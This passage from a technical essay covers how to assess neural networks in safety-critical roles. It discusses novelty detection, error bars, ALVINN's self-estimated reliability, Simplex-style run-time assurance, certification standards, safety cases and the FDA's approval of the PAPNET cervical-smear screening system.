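2. Place a bell-shaped bump on each one and average the bumps: p(x) = (1/N) Σₙ exp(−‖x − xₙ‖²/2s²) / (s√(2π))ᵈ, where s is the width of a bump and d the number of input variables.
3. Choose a threshold κ.
4. In use, calculate p(x) for each new input, and reject the network's output if p(x) is below κ.

For example, suppose the training data for an engine contains five temperatures, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 °C, and s is 5 °C. The density is 0.040 at 80 °C, 0.0023 at 100 °C and about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ at 20 °C, when the engine is cold.

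One way to choose κ is to guess how often novel inputs occur. If they make up a share r of all inputs and are equally likely anywhere between −20 and 130 °C, their density is 1/150. An input is then more likely to be novel than familiar when (1 − r) p(x) is less than r/150. With r = 1%, the monitor accepts temperatures up to about 107 °C, and with r = 10%, up to about 103 °C. The choice of r therefore has little effect here, and the monitor rejects the cold engine's temperature in both cases.

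A developer can also choose κ to give an acceptable rate of false alarms. If 1% of normal inputs fall below κ, a system that reads ten inputs a second raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. To limit false alarms to one every 100 hours, the developer must set κ so that only one normal input in 3.6 million falls below it. Finding that value from data alone takes several million normal inputs.

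Bishop demonstrated his procedure on a network that monitors oil flow in pipelines. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) describes the monitoring as non-invasive and the flow as a mixture of oil, water and gas. This is a demanding test because the fluids can travel in layers or mixed together, and an unfamiliar pattern could cause errors even when each reading is within its normal range. But it is only one application, and another system, such as an engine, would need a different threshold.

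Averaging a bump for every training example also takes time, because 7,300 examples require 7,300 exponentials for each new input. The mixture models that Fischer favoured use far fewer bumps. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) added bumps to such a model during training and used the same threshold in training and in operation, which left fewer settings to choose by hand. They applied the method to detecting epileptic seizures.

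In that application, novel inputs were what the system was meant to find. Tarassenko, Nairac and colleagues, in *Novelty detection in jet engines*, likewise modelled the vibration of normal engines during their acceptance tests, so that an unusual spectrum would point to a fault without the need for examples of every fault. *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* combined the two uses in a classifier that rejects faults it was not trained on, and reported results on a NASA diagnosis task.

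Nabney and colleagues point out that monitoring novelty can also reveal slow changes. If the share of rejected inputs rises from 1% to 5% over a year, the engine has probably worn or its use has changed, and the original test evidence no longer describes it well.

### Doubt is different from novelty

A classifier's probabilities can show that a familiar input is hard to classify. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, describes a rule that accepts the most probable class only if its probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a human expert. With a threshold of 80%, a medical image with a 60% probability of a tumour would go to a doctor.

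This rule does not protect against novel inputs. Suppose a classifier computes the probability of a fault as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and its training inputs lay between −2 and 2. At x = 20, where it had no training data, it gives a probability of 0.999999998 and passes the test.

Paven knew of this overconfidence, but found no practical technique in the literature for putting error bars on a classifier's probabilities. He suggested, among other things, reporting the data density next to each prediction. However, only experiments could turn a density into an accuracy figure, and he thought relying on them might be unacceptable at high safety integrity levels.

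### Error bars and the density of the data

For a network that predicts a number, error bars can combine noise and lack of data in a single figure. The Bayesian method considers many possible sets of weights instead of only the best one, and gives more importance to those that fit the data and the developer's prior expectations. Where data is plentiful, the plausible networks nearly agree. Elsewhere they differ. The variance of the prediction is

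σ²(x) = σ_w²(x) + σ_ν²

where σ_ν² is the variance of the noise and σ_w² comes from uncertainty about the weights. The usual approximation is σ_w² = gᵀA⁻¹g, where g lists how much the output changes with each weight, and the matrix A describes how tightly the data and the prior expectations constrain the weights.

Bishop had conjectured that σ_w² is inversely proportional to the density of the data. Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, examined when this holds. Their simplest case divides the input range into separate bins and estimates one value for each. If a bin contains n readings, then

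σ_w² = 1 / (n/σ_ν² + 1/σ₀²)

where σ₀ is the standard deviation before any data arrives. The table assumes noise of 1° and σ₀ = 10°.

| Readings in the bin | Standard deviation from the weights | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00° | 10.05° |
| 1 | 0.995° | 1.41° |
| 10 | 0.316° | 1.05° |
| 100 | 0.100° | 1.005° |

Williams and colleagues derived similar results for a wider class of models, which includes RBF networks with fixed centres. In experiments with one and two inputs, σ_w² was close to inversely proportional to the density wherever data was plentiful, including for small MLPs. But in those regions noise makes up nearly all of the total variance, as in the last row. They expected the relationship to break down in sparse regions, where it would be most useful to a monitor.

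The second row of the table shows a more dangerous problem. A single reading shrinks the error bars almost to the noise level. Suppose nearly all the ignition data comes from idle, where the noise is 1°, and one reading comes from full load, where it is 3°. A model that assumes constant noise will estimate the noise at about 1° and give a margin of ±2.8° at full load. The correct margin is ±8.5°, because both that reading and the next one vary by 3°. The model's margin would contain the next reading only about half the time. Williams and colleagues described this effect and were working on models in which the noise varies with the input.

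Error bars are also reliable only if the rest of the model is right. In the models that Williams and colleagues analysed, the error bars for a fixed noise level depend only on where the training inputs lie, not on the targets. A model that cannot reproduce the true function therefore gets the same error bars as one that can. Williams and colleagues mention this source of error but do not address it.

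Bishop and Qazaz point out that maximum likelihood, the usual way of estimating the noise level, can systematically underestimate it because the model has already fitted some of the noise. For a linear model with 73 weights and 200 examples, the estimated variance averages 64% of the true value, so the error bars are about 20% too narrow. This may partly explain why Questar's error bars were unreliable on new data.

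Paven also described training a second network to predict the size of the first one's errors. This works even for a system of several networks, because it needs only the final predictions and the targets. But the second network can also be wrong, so the assessor has to check it too.

Error bars can also be valid but too wide to be useful. Paven proposed checking their width at many random points near the data, scattering the points around each example by about half the local spacing between examples. He advised against drawing the points from a density model, because few of them would fall in the sparse regions where error bars are widest.

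### How ALVINN estimated its own reliability

ALVINN was a network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a test vehicle from camera images. Each image had 30 × 32 = 960 pixels, and 30 output units represented steering directions. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau added 960 output units and trained the network to reproduce the image as well as steer. Training used several hundred images from about three minutes of human driving.

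The network had far fewer hidden units than pixels, so it could not store arbitrary images. It could encode only features that were common in training, such as the edges of the road. A fork or an extra lane therefore came out badly in the reproduction. Pomerleau measured the similarity between the image I and its reconstruction R by their correlation,

ρ = (mean of I × R − mean of I × mean of R) / (σ_I σ_R)

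where σ_I and σ_R are the standard deviations of the pixel values. He used 1 − ρ as the reconstruction error.

He then compared this error with the steering error, measured against a person's steering, along a quarter of a mile of road that widened from one lane to two. The correlation between the two errors was 0.92. This is strong evidence that the method can recognise an unfamiliar type of road, but weaker evidence that it can pick out individual mistakes on a familiar one. If half the images come from each type of road, and both errors jump by about seven times their normal variation when the road changes, the jump alone gives a correlation of 0.92, even if the errors are unrelated on either part.

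The vehicle drove faster when the network reconstructed the image better. A sudden rise in the reconstruction error also confirmed that the vehicle had reached an expected intersection, which helped to locate it on a map. When several networks ran in parallel, the system used whichever reconstructed the image best. It drove this way on roads with one, two and four lanes at up to 30 miles per hour. If all the networks reconstructed the image badly, the system could detect that none of them suited the road.

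Pomerleau's main worry was that reproducing irrelevant details might interfere with steering, though he had not seen this happen. Small objects seem a bigger safety problem. Suppose the reconstruction is perfect except for an obstacle that covers 10 of the 960 pixels. If these pixels are two standard deviations brighter than average and the network fills them in with the average brightness, ρ is still 0.98, so the image looks familiar although the road is blocked.

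### The chance of an undetected failure

A monitor based on error bars can miss failures even when the error bars are correct. Paven proposed a way to calculate how often. His example has a failure limit of 1.6, which could represent the highest speed an engine can endure. The monitor raises an alarm if the error bars, two standard deviations on each side of the prediction, reach the limit. The assessor takes a representative set of inputs and works through them:

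1. Calculate the prediction and its standard deviation for each input.
2. If the error bars reach the limit, count the chance of an undetected failure as zero, because the monitor raises an alarm.
3. Otherwise, calculate the probability that the true value exceeds the limit.
4. Average the results over all the inputs.

For a prediction of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the upper error bar is 1.4, which is below the limit of 1.6, so there is no alarm. The limit is four standard deviations above the prediction, and a normally distributed value exceeds it with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows three other inputs.

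| Prediction | Standard deviation | Upper error bar | Alarm | Chance of undetected failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.1 | 1.40 | No | 0.00003 |
| 1.35 | 0.1 | 1.55 | No | 0.0062 |
| 1.50 | 0.1 | 1.70 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.2 | 1.20 | No | 0.00003 |

The average is 0.0016, almost entirely because of the second input, which narrowly avoids triggering an alarm. Wider error bars would trigger an alarm for that input but also cause more false alarms. The present error bars already trigger an alarm for the third input, which has an 84% chance of being safe. Paven noted that the same procedure can calculate how often the monitor raises false alarms.

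The result depends heavily on the standard deviations. If the true standard deviation for the first input is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the limit is only two standard deviations away and the chance of failure is about 0.023, roughly 700 times higher. The monitor still raises no alarm, because it uses 0.1. With 0.2, the upper error bar would be exactly 1.6.

The failure probability also depends on the shape of the distribution. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom looks much like a normal distribution but produces extreme values more often. With the same standard deviation of 0.1, it gives a failure probability of about 0.003, roughly 100 times the original figure.

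Paven considered it an advantage that the procedure needs no target values, because the assessor can then use any number of inputs. But without target values, the result is not checked against real outcomes. Confirming a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵ by observation would take about 145,000 tests without failure, so the calculation does not remove the limits on the failure rates that can be claimed. It is more useful for comparing alarm settings and finding the inputs that contribute most to the risk.

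### Why unfamiliar inputs can look familiar

Density estimates get worse quickly as the number of inputs grows. In 1986 the statistician Bernard Silverman calculated how many examples it takes to estimate the density at the centre of a simple bell-shaped distribution to within roughly 30%. It takes 4 examples with one input, 768 with five and about 842,000 with ten. A monitor also has to judge the edges of the distribution, where examples are sparse and the density is harder to estimate than at the centre.

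Density can mislead a monitor even if the estimate is perfect. Suppose an input consists of 100 independent sensor readings, each normally distributed. Density is highest where every reading equals its average, at about 5 × 10²¹ times the density of a typical input. But real inputs are almost never close to that point, because some readings are high and others low. If a fault makes the equipment send the average value on every channel, the monitor will treat that input as the most familiar one possible.

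Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) reported a similar effect in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained several modern density models on small photographs of objects such as dogs, trucks and horses. The models assigned a higher density to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of images they had been trained on, so a monitor with a simple density threshold would have accepted the house numbers.

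Researchers now call this problem out-of-distribution detection and still use probabilities, densities and reconstruction errors to address it. Modern image classifiers often remain overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and many detectors still depend on a fairly arbitrary threshold. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues proved that in some settings no method can learn the task from ordinary training data alone, because the data does not determine what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. They also found conditions under which the task can be learned, so the result does not rule out a good detector for a particular machine.

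A network can also fail on familiar inputs. The example network's added dip at (0.55, 0.05) could lie among thousands of training points without containing any of them. A density monitor would then accept inputs inside the dip. Adversarial examples are a more serious case, because they lie extremely close to ordinary images. If half of a network's failures occur on familiar inputs, even a perfect novelty detector can at most halve the failure rate.

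### Handing over to a simpler controller

In a control loop, the monitor can check the state of the machine instead of checking the network. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture, to let engineers install new control software on a running system without risking an accident if the software was faulty. The ​architecture has a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch that gives control to the simple one before the machine reaches a state it cannot recover from. The same design works with a neural network as the complex controller.

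Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a similar approach in the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller has a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

The switch needs a recovery region, a set of states from which the simple controller can always bring the machine back. A Lyapunov function V for the simple controller provides one. Engineers choose c so that every state with V ≤ c is safe and within the actuators' limits. In operation, the monitor only has to evaluate V.

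The unstable machine from the previous section, x′ = x + u with u between −1 and 1, shows why the timing of detection matters. Suppose the machine breaks if x reaches 2. The simple controller can bring it back only if x is less than 1, because beyond that point even a full correction is too weak. At x = 1.5 the machine is still undamaged, but no controller can keep x from reaching 2.

The monitor therefore has to switch before x reaches 1. In the worst case, the network applies a full command in the wrong direction until the simple controller takes over. If the handover takes T seconds, x can grow from x₀ to (x₀ + 1)eᵀ − 1 in that time. The latest safe switching point is therefore

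x₀ = 2e⁻ᵀ − 1

| Time to hand over | Latest safe switching point |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.81 |
| 0.2 seconds | 0.64 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.21 |
| 0.7 seconds | None |

Disturbances reduce the margin further. If a gust can add up to 0.2 to x′, recovery is possible only below x = 0.8, and the switching point for a delay of 0.1 seconds falls from 0.81 to 0.61. A sensor error of up to 0.05 lowers it further, to 0.56. In simulation, the first monitor on NASA's F-15 disconnected the network too late for similar reasons.

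The assessor has to verify several parts of such a system:

- The simple controller must bring the machine back from every state in the recovery region, including when actuators saturate and disturbances are at their worst.
- The monitor must measure the state accurately enough and in time. If it shares a sensor or a processor with the network, one fault can disable both.
- The switching rule must guarantee that the machine is still in the recovery region when the simple controller actually takes over, and not only when the alarm goes off.
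- The rule for returning control to the network must not make the system switch rapidly back and forth, since the proof for the simple controller does not cover that.

If all this holds, even an arbitrarily bad network cannot cause the accident that the monitor guards against. This guarantee is much stronger than any that novelty detection can give, and it does not get harder to prove as the network grows. The network's quality affects only how often the simple controller takes over. But the guarantee depends on a model of the machine, and damage that changes the machine can shrink the recovery region without the monitor detecting it.

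Engineers now call this approach run-time assurance. The standards organisation ASTM published a practice for using it in unmanned aircraft in 2017 and extended the practice to aircraft in general in 2021. Cofer and colleagues followed the 2017 version in a demonstration with a neural network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway (*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2020). They used several different monitors and generated critical components from formal specifications. The system stayed safe in the demonstration even when the network had defects.

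The taxiing example also shows a difficulty with this approach. The network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a monitor that relied on this estimate would be wrong whenever the network was. The monitor needs another source, such as satellite positioning. No simple verified program could find the road in ALVINN's place, so the only choices were to stop the vehicle or alert a person. At 30 miles per hour, a vehicle travels 27 metres in the two seconds that a driver might need to take over, so a warning given only when the vehicle reaches a fork would be too late.

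## Deciding whether to accept the system

At the end of the work, the assessor must decide whether to accept the system. The evidence may include a specification, data records, test results, a proof about the output and the design of a monitor. In the 1990s, standards listed what developers of safety-related software had to do. Some industries also required a safety case, a documented argument that the system was acceptably safe for a particular use.

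### What the standards of the period required

DO-178B, like its predecessor, relied on tracing requirements to code. Developers refined high-level requirements into low-level ones precise enough to program from, and code that did not trace to any requirement was suspect.

The example network shows why this does not work for weights. Its only requirement is that y never falls below −0.1. Changing the second output weight from −1 to −1.2 breaks the requirement, because y is then −0.15 at (1, 0). Changing the first output weight from 1 to 0.8 also gives −0.15. But if both weights grow by 20%, the requirement still holds. Meeting the requirement depends on how the weights relate to each other, so no single weight implements it. A developer could link every weight to the requirement in a table, but the table would not help a reviewer find a mistake.

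As with test coverage, the rules for tracing depended on how serious a failure could be. At Levels A to C, which cover catastrophic, hazardous and major failures, developers had to trace code to low-level requirements. At Level D, for minor failures, they mainly had to test the software against its high-level requirements, which can also be done for a network. Applicants could also propose other methods, such as exhaustively testing simple, isolated software with a limited set of inputs. Zakrzewski's grid tests for fuel gauges come close to such exhaustive testing. DO-178B was therefore a serious obstacle to using networks in critical roles, but it did not ban them.

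Defence Standard 00-55, from Britain's Ministry of Defence, posed a different obstacle. It required the most critical software to have a specification in mathematical notation and formal arguments that the design met it. The example network could comply because its specification fits on one line and interval analysis proves that the network meets it. Nobody had defined wakefulness mathematically, so neither the Questar sleep monitor nor a conventional program for scoring sleep could have complied.

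An annex to the software part of IEC 61508 grades design techniques for each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. It grades "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as neutral at SIL 1 and not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The standard is often described as advising against artificial intelligence, but this entry covers only its use for fault correction. A developer who uses a technique that is not recommended has to justify the choice to the assessor.

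The entry concerns systems that use artificial intelligence to respond to faults. It would cover the learning networks on NASA's F-15, which compensated for a frozen control surface, but not a fixed network that estimates how much fuel is in a tank. The fixed network would still have to meet the standard's other requirements for specification, design and verification, which were written with ordinary programs in mind.

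### Building a safety case

Defence Standard 00-55 defined a software safety case as a "reasoned justification based on objective evidence" that the software satisfies its safety requirements. The first step is to list what could go wrong, and Kurd and Kelly describe two techniques for doing so. In function failure analysis, engineers consider what happens if a function is missing or gives a wrong output. In the other technique, a software version of the hazard studies used in chemical plants, they apply a list of guide words to each part of the design. For example, an engineer reviewing an ignition network would use the words "early" and "late" to ask what happens if the spark comes too soon or too late.

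The safety case then breaks the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. Kurd and Kelly used a diagram notation for such arguments and proposed four criteria that a neural network should meet. The table applies the criteria to the example network.

| Criterion | Evidence for the example network |
|---|---|
| The network computes the intended function, or a safe part of it | None, because the requirement covers only safety |
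| Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, including during learning | The weights are fixed, so the same input gives the same output |
| It tolerates faulty inputs | The software can clip inputs to the permitted range |
| It does not produce hazardous outputs | Interval analysis proves that y stays above −0.1 |

If a faulty sensor reports x₂ = −0.5 when x₁ is 0.5, the network's output is −0.76. If the software first clips x₂ to 0, the output is 0. But Kurd and Kelly define a faulty input as one outside the specified range, which leaves out many real faults. For example, if both inputs should be 0.5 but the second sensor sticks at 0, the output is 0 instead of 0.76, even though the faulty input and the output are both within their limits.

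For the last criterion, Kurd and Kelly suggest monitors or limits on the output. A limiter would prevent an output below −0.1 even in the version of the network with the dangerous dip. A fixed limit works only if the same outputs are dangerous in every situation. An ignition timing that is safe at light load may damage the engine at full load, so a single limit would be either too loose at full load or too restrictive at light load.

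The criterion about the intended function is the hardest to meet. Kurd and Kelly did not think it could be shown by black-box methods alone, such as varying the inputs and observing the output. They wanted an analysis of the network's internal structure, in which each weight or unit has a meaning that an engineer can check.

Kurd and Kelly's criteria are a useful checklist but a weak basis for deciding whether to accept a system. Kurd and Kelly define "acceptably safe" as meeting the criteria, so they give no independent reason to believe that a network that meets the criteria is safe enough. They also set no failure rates. They presented the criteria as preliminary and left the detailed supporting arguments to later work.

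### A network designed for its safety case

In 2004 Kurd and Kelly proposed a restricted network that would be easier to analyse. They based it on the fuzzy self-organising map, an existing design in which each unit stands for a readable rule, such as "if the engine is cold and the load is low, set the timing to 8°". An input can partly match several rules, and the network's output is the average of those rules' outputs, weighted by how well each matches.

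Suppose an input matches a cold-engine rule with weight 0.4 and a warm-engine rule with weight 0.6. The first rule gives 8° and the second gives 25°, so the output is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 25 = 18.2°. If hazard analysis limits the first rule's output to between 5° and 10° and the second's to between 20° and 28°, the combined output for this input must lie between 14° and 20.8°.

The limits still hold if the network learns in use, as long as learning changes only the rules' answers and keeps each answer within its range. An assessor can then approve the ranges once instead of reassessing the network after every change. This is an improvement over banning learning after deployment.

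The safety argument relies on the same property of interpolation that made lookup tables acceptable in aircraft. The restricted network also has some of a table's disadvantages. If each input has five ranges and every combination needs a rule, six inputs require 15,625 rules. Engineers must know safe limits for every rule, and they could not provide such limits for a task like scoring sleep. Learning also stops at the limits, so if a worn engine needs 30° and the rule allows at most 28°, the network can never learn the right setting.

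### How PAPNET won approval

While researchers were discussing how to argue that a network was safe, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one for cancer screening. PAPNET, made by Neuromedical Systems, checked cervical smears for abnormal cells, which can be precursors of cancer that doctors can remove. Technicians look for these cells through a microscope and can easily miss them, because a slide may contain only a few among tens of thousands of normal ones.

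The approval was for a narrow use. According to FDA's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996), PAPNET was to help laboratories recheck smears that they had already reported as negative, in addition to their usual quality control. The process had four steps:

1. A technician examined the slide under a microscope in the usual way and reported it as negative.
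2. PAPNET photographed the slide, and its neural network selected up to 128 images that were likely to contain abnormalities.
3. A technician looked at these images and decided whether to examine the slide under a microscope again.
4. If the second examination found abnormal cells, the laboratory corrected its report.

The company applied for approval in September 1994. The Gray Sheet's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc* reports that the company's clinical trial involved ten laboratories and 12,052 samples from 10,003 patients over 18 months. An FDA advisory panel recommended approval on 7 August 1995, and the agency approved the system on 8 November.

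The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet* reports a test on 1,247 smears, of which 534 were abnormal. PAPNET detected 517 of these, or 97%. If the abnormal smears were a random sample, the true miss rate was probably between 2% and 5%. A shutdown system with that failure probability would meet only the SIL 1 target. Abnormal smears made up 43% of the test, far more than a laboratory normally sees, which may have made the readers more alert. A high detection rate alone also doesn't show that a system is useful, because a system that flagged every slide would detect every abnormal smear.

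Other evidence came from a search for real laboratory errors. In *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears*, Koss, Sherman and colleagues used PAPNET to re-examine 487 earlier smears from 228 women with biopsy-confirmed cervical cancer or serious precancerous lesions. Ten laboratories had reported these smears as negative. The controls were 9,666 other smears with negative reports.

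| Group | Re-examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Women with confirmed disease | 228 women, 487 smears | Missed abnormalities in 72 women (31.6%) |
| The same women, without the most debatable categories | 228 women, 487 smears | Missed lesions or cancer in 44 women (19.3%) |
| Controls | 9,666 smears | Missed lesions in 127 smears (1.3%) |

These results show that laboratories had missed many abnormalities visible on the slides. They are weaker evidence that PAPNET finds missed abnormalities better than a person would. Koss and colleagues estimated that PAPNET increased the yield of quality control rescreening about fivefold, but they compared it with the laboratories' historical records, not with people rechecking the same slides. The FDA later approved a stronger claim, based on a study of more than 16,000 patients. According to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*, the company could say that PAPNET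 would find at least 7.1 times as many missed abnormalities as manual re-examination of the same number of smears.

### Why clinical evidence was enough

Nobody had to prove anything about PAPNET's weights, because the system could do little harm in this role. If PAPNET missed an abnormality, the patient was usually no worse off, since without the system the laboratory would have filed the negative report and done nothing more. If it selected a normal cell, a technician could look at the image and reject the cell.

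The technician who looked at the 128 images could therefore reject false alarms but could not catch a cell that the network had left out. This limitation was acceptable because a person had already examined the whole slide.

Even a perfect network could not have found every false negative. McCrory, Matchar and Bastian (1999), in *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology*, attribute about two-thirds of them to sampling, meaning the abnormal cells never reached the slide. So of 300 false negatives, rechecking the slides could correct at most about 100. The FDA needed to know only whether PAPNET found enough of these to be worth using.

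The trial could also measure the outcome directly, because laboratories had thousands of real slides, biopsies could confirm disease, and failures were common enough to count. An assessor of a flight control network has none of these advantages. The disease also usually develops slowly, so a later smear may catch what an earlier one missed.

An add-on can still do harm if people rely on it too much. Suppose technicians miss 10 of 100 abnormal slides and PAPNET finds 7 of those, leaving 3 undetected. If the technicians become careless and miss 40, and PAPNET again finds 70% of them, 12 remain undetected, which is more than the 10 originally missed without PAPNET. An assessor therefore has to consider how people will work with the system, not just how well it performs on slides.

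### What happened after approval

Later studies were less favourable. Chang and Blank describe one at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology, where researchers used PAPNET to recheck 5,478 smears that staff had found normal or benign. PAPNET cleared 71%, and the rest were examined again under a microscope. According to *Studies show mixed results for Papnet*, finding each low-grade lesion cost between $17,475 and $101,343. The researchers thought that screening more women, especially those who had never had a smear, would probably reduce illness and death far more cheaply.

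The higher figure is exactly 5,478 times $18.50, which is close to the $20 the company planned to charge per smear. This suggests that the rescreening found only one such lesion. At the rate Koss and colleagues found in their controls, 5,478 smears would have contained about 72 low-grade or more serious lesions. The quality of the original screening and the criteria for counting a lesion may explain part of this difference, but it is too large for an assessor to assume that the trial results would apply to another laboratory.

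A British trial tested PAPNET in a more demanding use, assisting with the first examination instead of a second one. *Assessment of automated primary screening on PAPNET of cervical smears* (Bosanquet, 1999) reports that PAPNET-assisted screening correctly identified 82% of abnormal smears, against 83% for conventional screening. It also recognised more of the negative smears (77% against 42%) and took less time per smear (3.9 minutes against 10.4).

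The technician's task looks almost the same whether PAPNET is used for first screening or as a second check, but the safety argument is different. In first screening, a technician may never examine the full slide, so an abnormality that the network leaves out can go undetected. The evidence for PAPNET as a second check could not show whether first screening was safe, so first screening needed its own trial. A small loss in detection might be acceptable if laboratories used the time saved to screen more women.

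FDA records show that PAPNET's approval was withdrawn on 4 June 2009, but not why. Neural networks are still used to read cervical smears. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* concerns a newer product from Hologic, and the agency now has a separate device category for digital slide imaging systems with an artificial intelligence algorithm.

### Two judgements compared with what regulators approved

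The optimism of Nabney and colleagues and the scepticism of Kurd and Kelly conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different levels of risk. Nabney and colleagues relied partly on rules of thumb and accepted that this was undesirable for systems that need the highest integrity. Kurd and Kelly were mainly interested in those systems. Nabney and colleagues also had not yet worked out how to relate networks to safety integrity levels or how to assess networks in closed control loops.

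Nabney and colleagues accepted test results as sufficient when combined with evidence of a careful development process, while Kurd and Kelly wanted an argument about the finished network itself.

The PAPNET case supports Nabney and colleagues on this point. The FDA accepted clinical tests without an analysis of the network's internal structure, which was reasonable for a device used as a second check. Kurd and Kelly's first criterion, applied strictly, would have excluded a device that could find cancers laboratories had missed.

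But PAPNET also fits Kurd and Kelly's observation that networks were mostly limited to advice. They cited Paulo Lisboa's 2001 survey for HSE, *Industrial Use of Safety-Related Artificial Neural Networks*. Lisboa found products in routine use in cancer screening and in fire detection for office buildings. Fire detectors don't fit the advisory description well because, although they may warn people rather than control a machine, nobody reviews the cases where they don't raise an alarm.

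The networks on the X-36 and the F-15 also did more than give advice, although only in experimental aircraft under restrictions. Kurd and Kelly were wrong to claim a "complete absence of analytical certification methods", because Zakrzewski had published one in 2001 for networks that replace lookup tables. The method covered a narrow class of problems, but it provided the type of argument they were asking for.

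Two simpler questions explain the approvals better than either judgement does: what would happen without the network, and which of its mistakes can something else catch? Both questions had good answers for PAPNET. Questar's classification as a diagnostic aid sounded just as safe, but a doctor who relied on Questar's score might not recognise a bad score. An assessor should therefore not accept the word "advisory" as a safety argument.

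### What an assessor can use in 2026

Standards committees have spent the past few years adapting the old rules to machine learning. The car industry's main functional safety standard, ISO 26262, which was adapted from IEC 61508, shows why this was necessary. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) concluded from workshops with Swedish automotive experts that the standard largely conflicts with the nature of deep neural networks. Two of the standard's techniques, source code review and exhaustive coverage testing, do not work for these networks. The paper recommended safety cages, which monitor a network and restrict what it can do, and tests of the whole system in simulation.

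ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, fills part of this gap for road vehicles. It covers the data, the development of the network and its monitoring in use, and requires developers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO must later revise, replace or withdraw. Manufacturers can choose whether to follow ISO/PAS 8800, and it sets no general limit on a network's failure rate.

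In aviation, DO-178C replaced DO-178B in 2011 and kept the chain from requirements to code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance offers another route for machine learning. It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work with a person who stays in charge (Level 2). It excludes systems that act with little or no human oversight (Level 3) and networks that keep learning in service. The guidance is not binding, and the formal specifications the agency put forward in November 2025 were a proposal for consultation.

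SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been developing a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. It describes a development process for networks whose weights no longer change after training, which makes it the closest successor to DO-178B for such networks. It was still a draft in 2025.

| Document | Status | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, second edition | Published in 2010; third edition in draft in 2025 | Advises against artificial intelligence for fault correction at SIL 2 to 4 |
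| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024; voluntary | Covers only road vehicles |
| European aviation guidance | Published in 2024; not binding | Excludes Level 3 and learning in service |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | In draft in 2025 | Excludes learning in service |

For industrial plant, the second edition of IEC 61508 kept the old entry on artificial intelligence with the same grades. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts applications by whether artificial intelligence carries out a safety function, helps engineers develop one, or is separate from it. It also classifies the technology by whether existing standards are enough to assess it, extra methods could fill the gaps, or no adequate methods exist. The report offers advice but sets no requirements.

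An assessor still has to choose methods with little guidance. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems* (Perez Cerrolaza, 2023) describes the literature as vast and fragmented. A report from Sweden's nuclear regulator, SSM (2025), finds an evident lack of guidance on which machine learning method to use for which application.

Much of industry still relies on human review, even though AI now also controls some vehicles and robots. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from HSE's survey in detail, and both depend on such review. One organisation uses cameras to detect unsafe behaviour, and supervisors review the results. The other uses a language model to write safety documents for low-risk tasks only. Managers check the documents, and the entry lists no other form of assurance.
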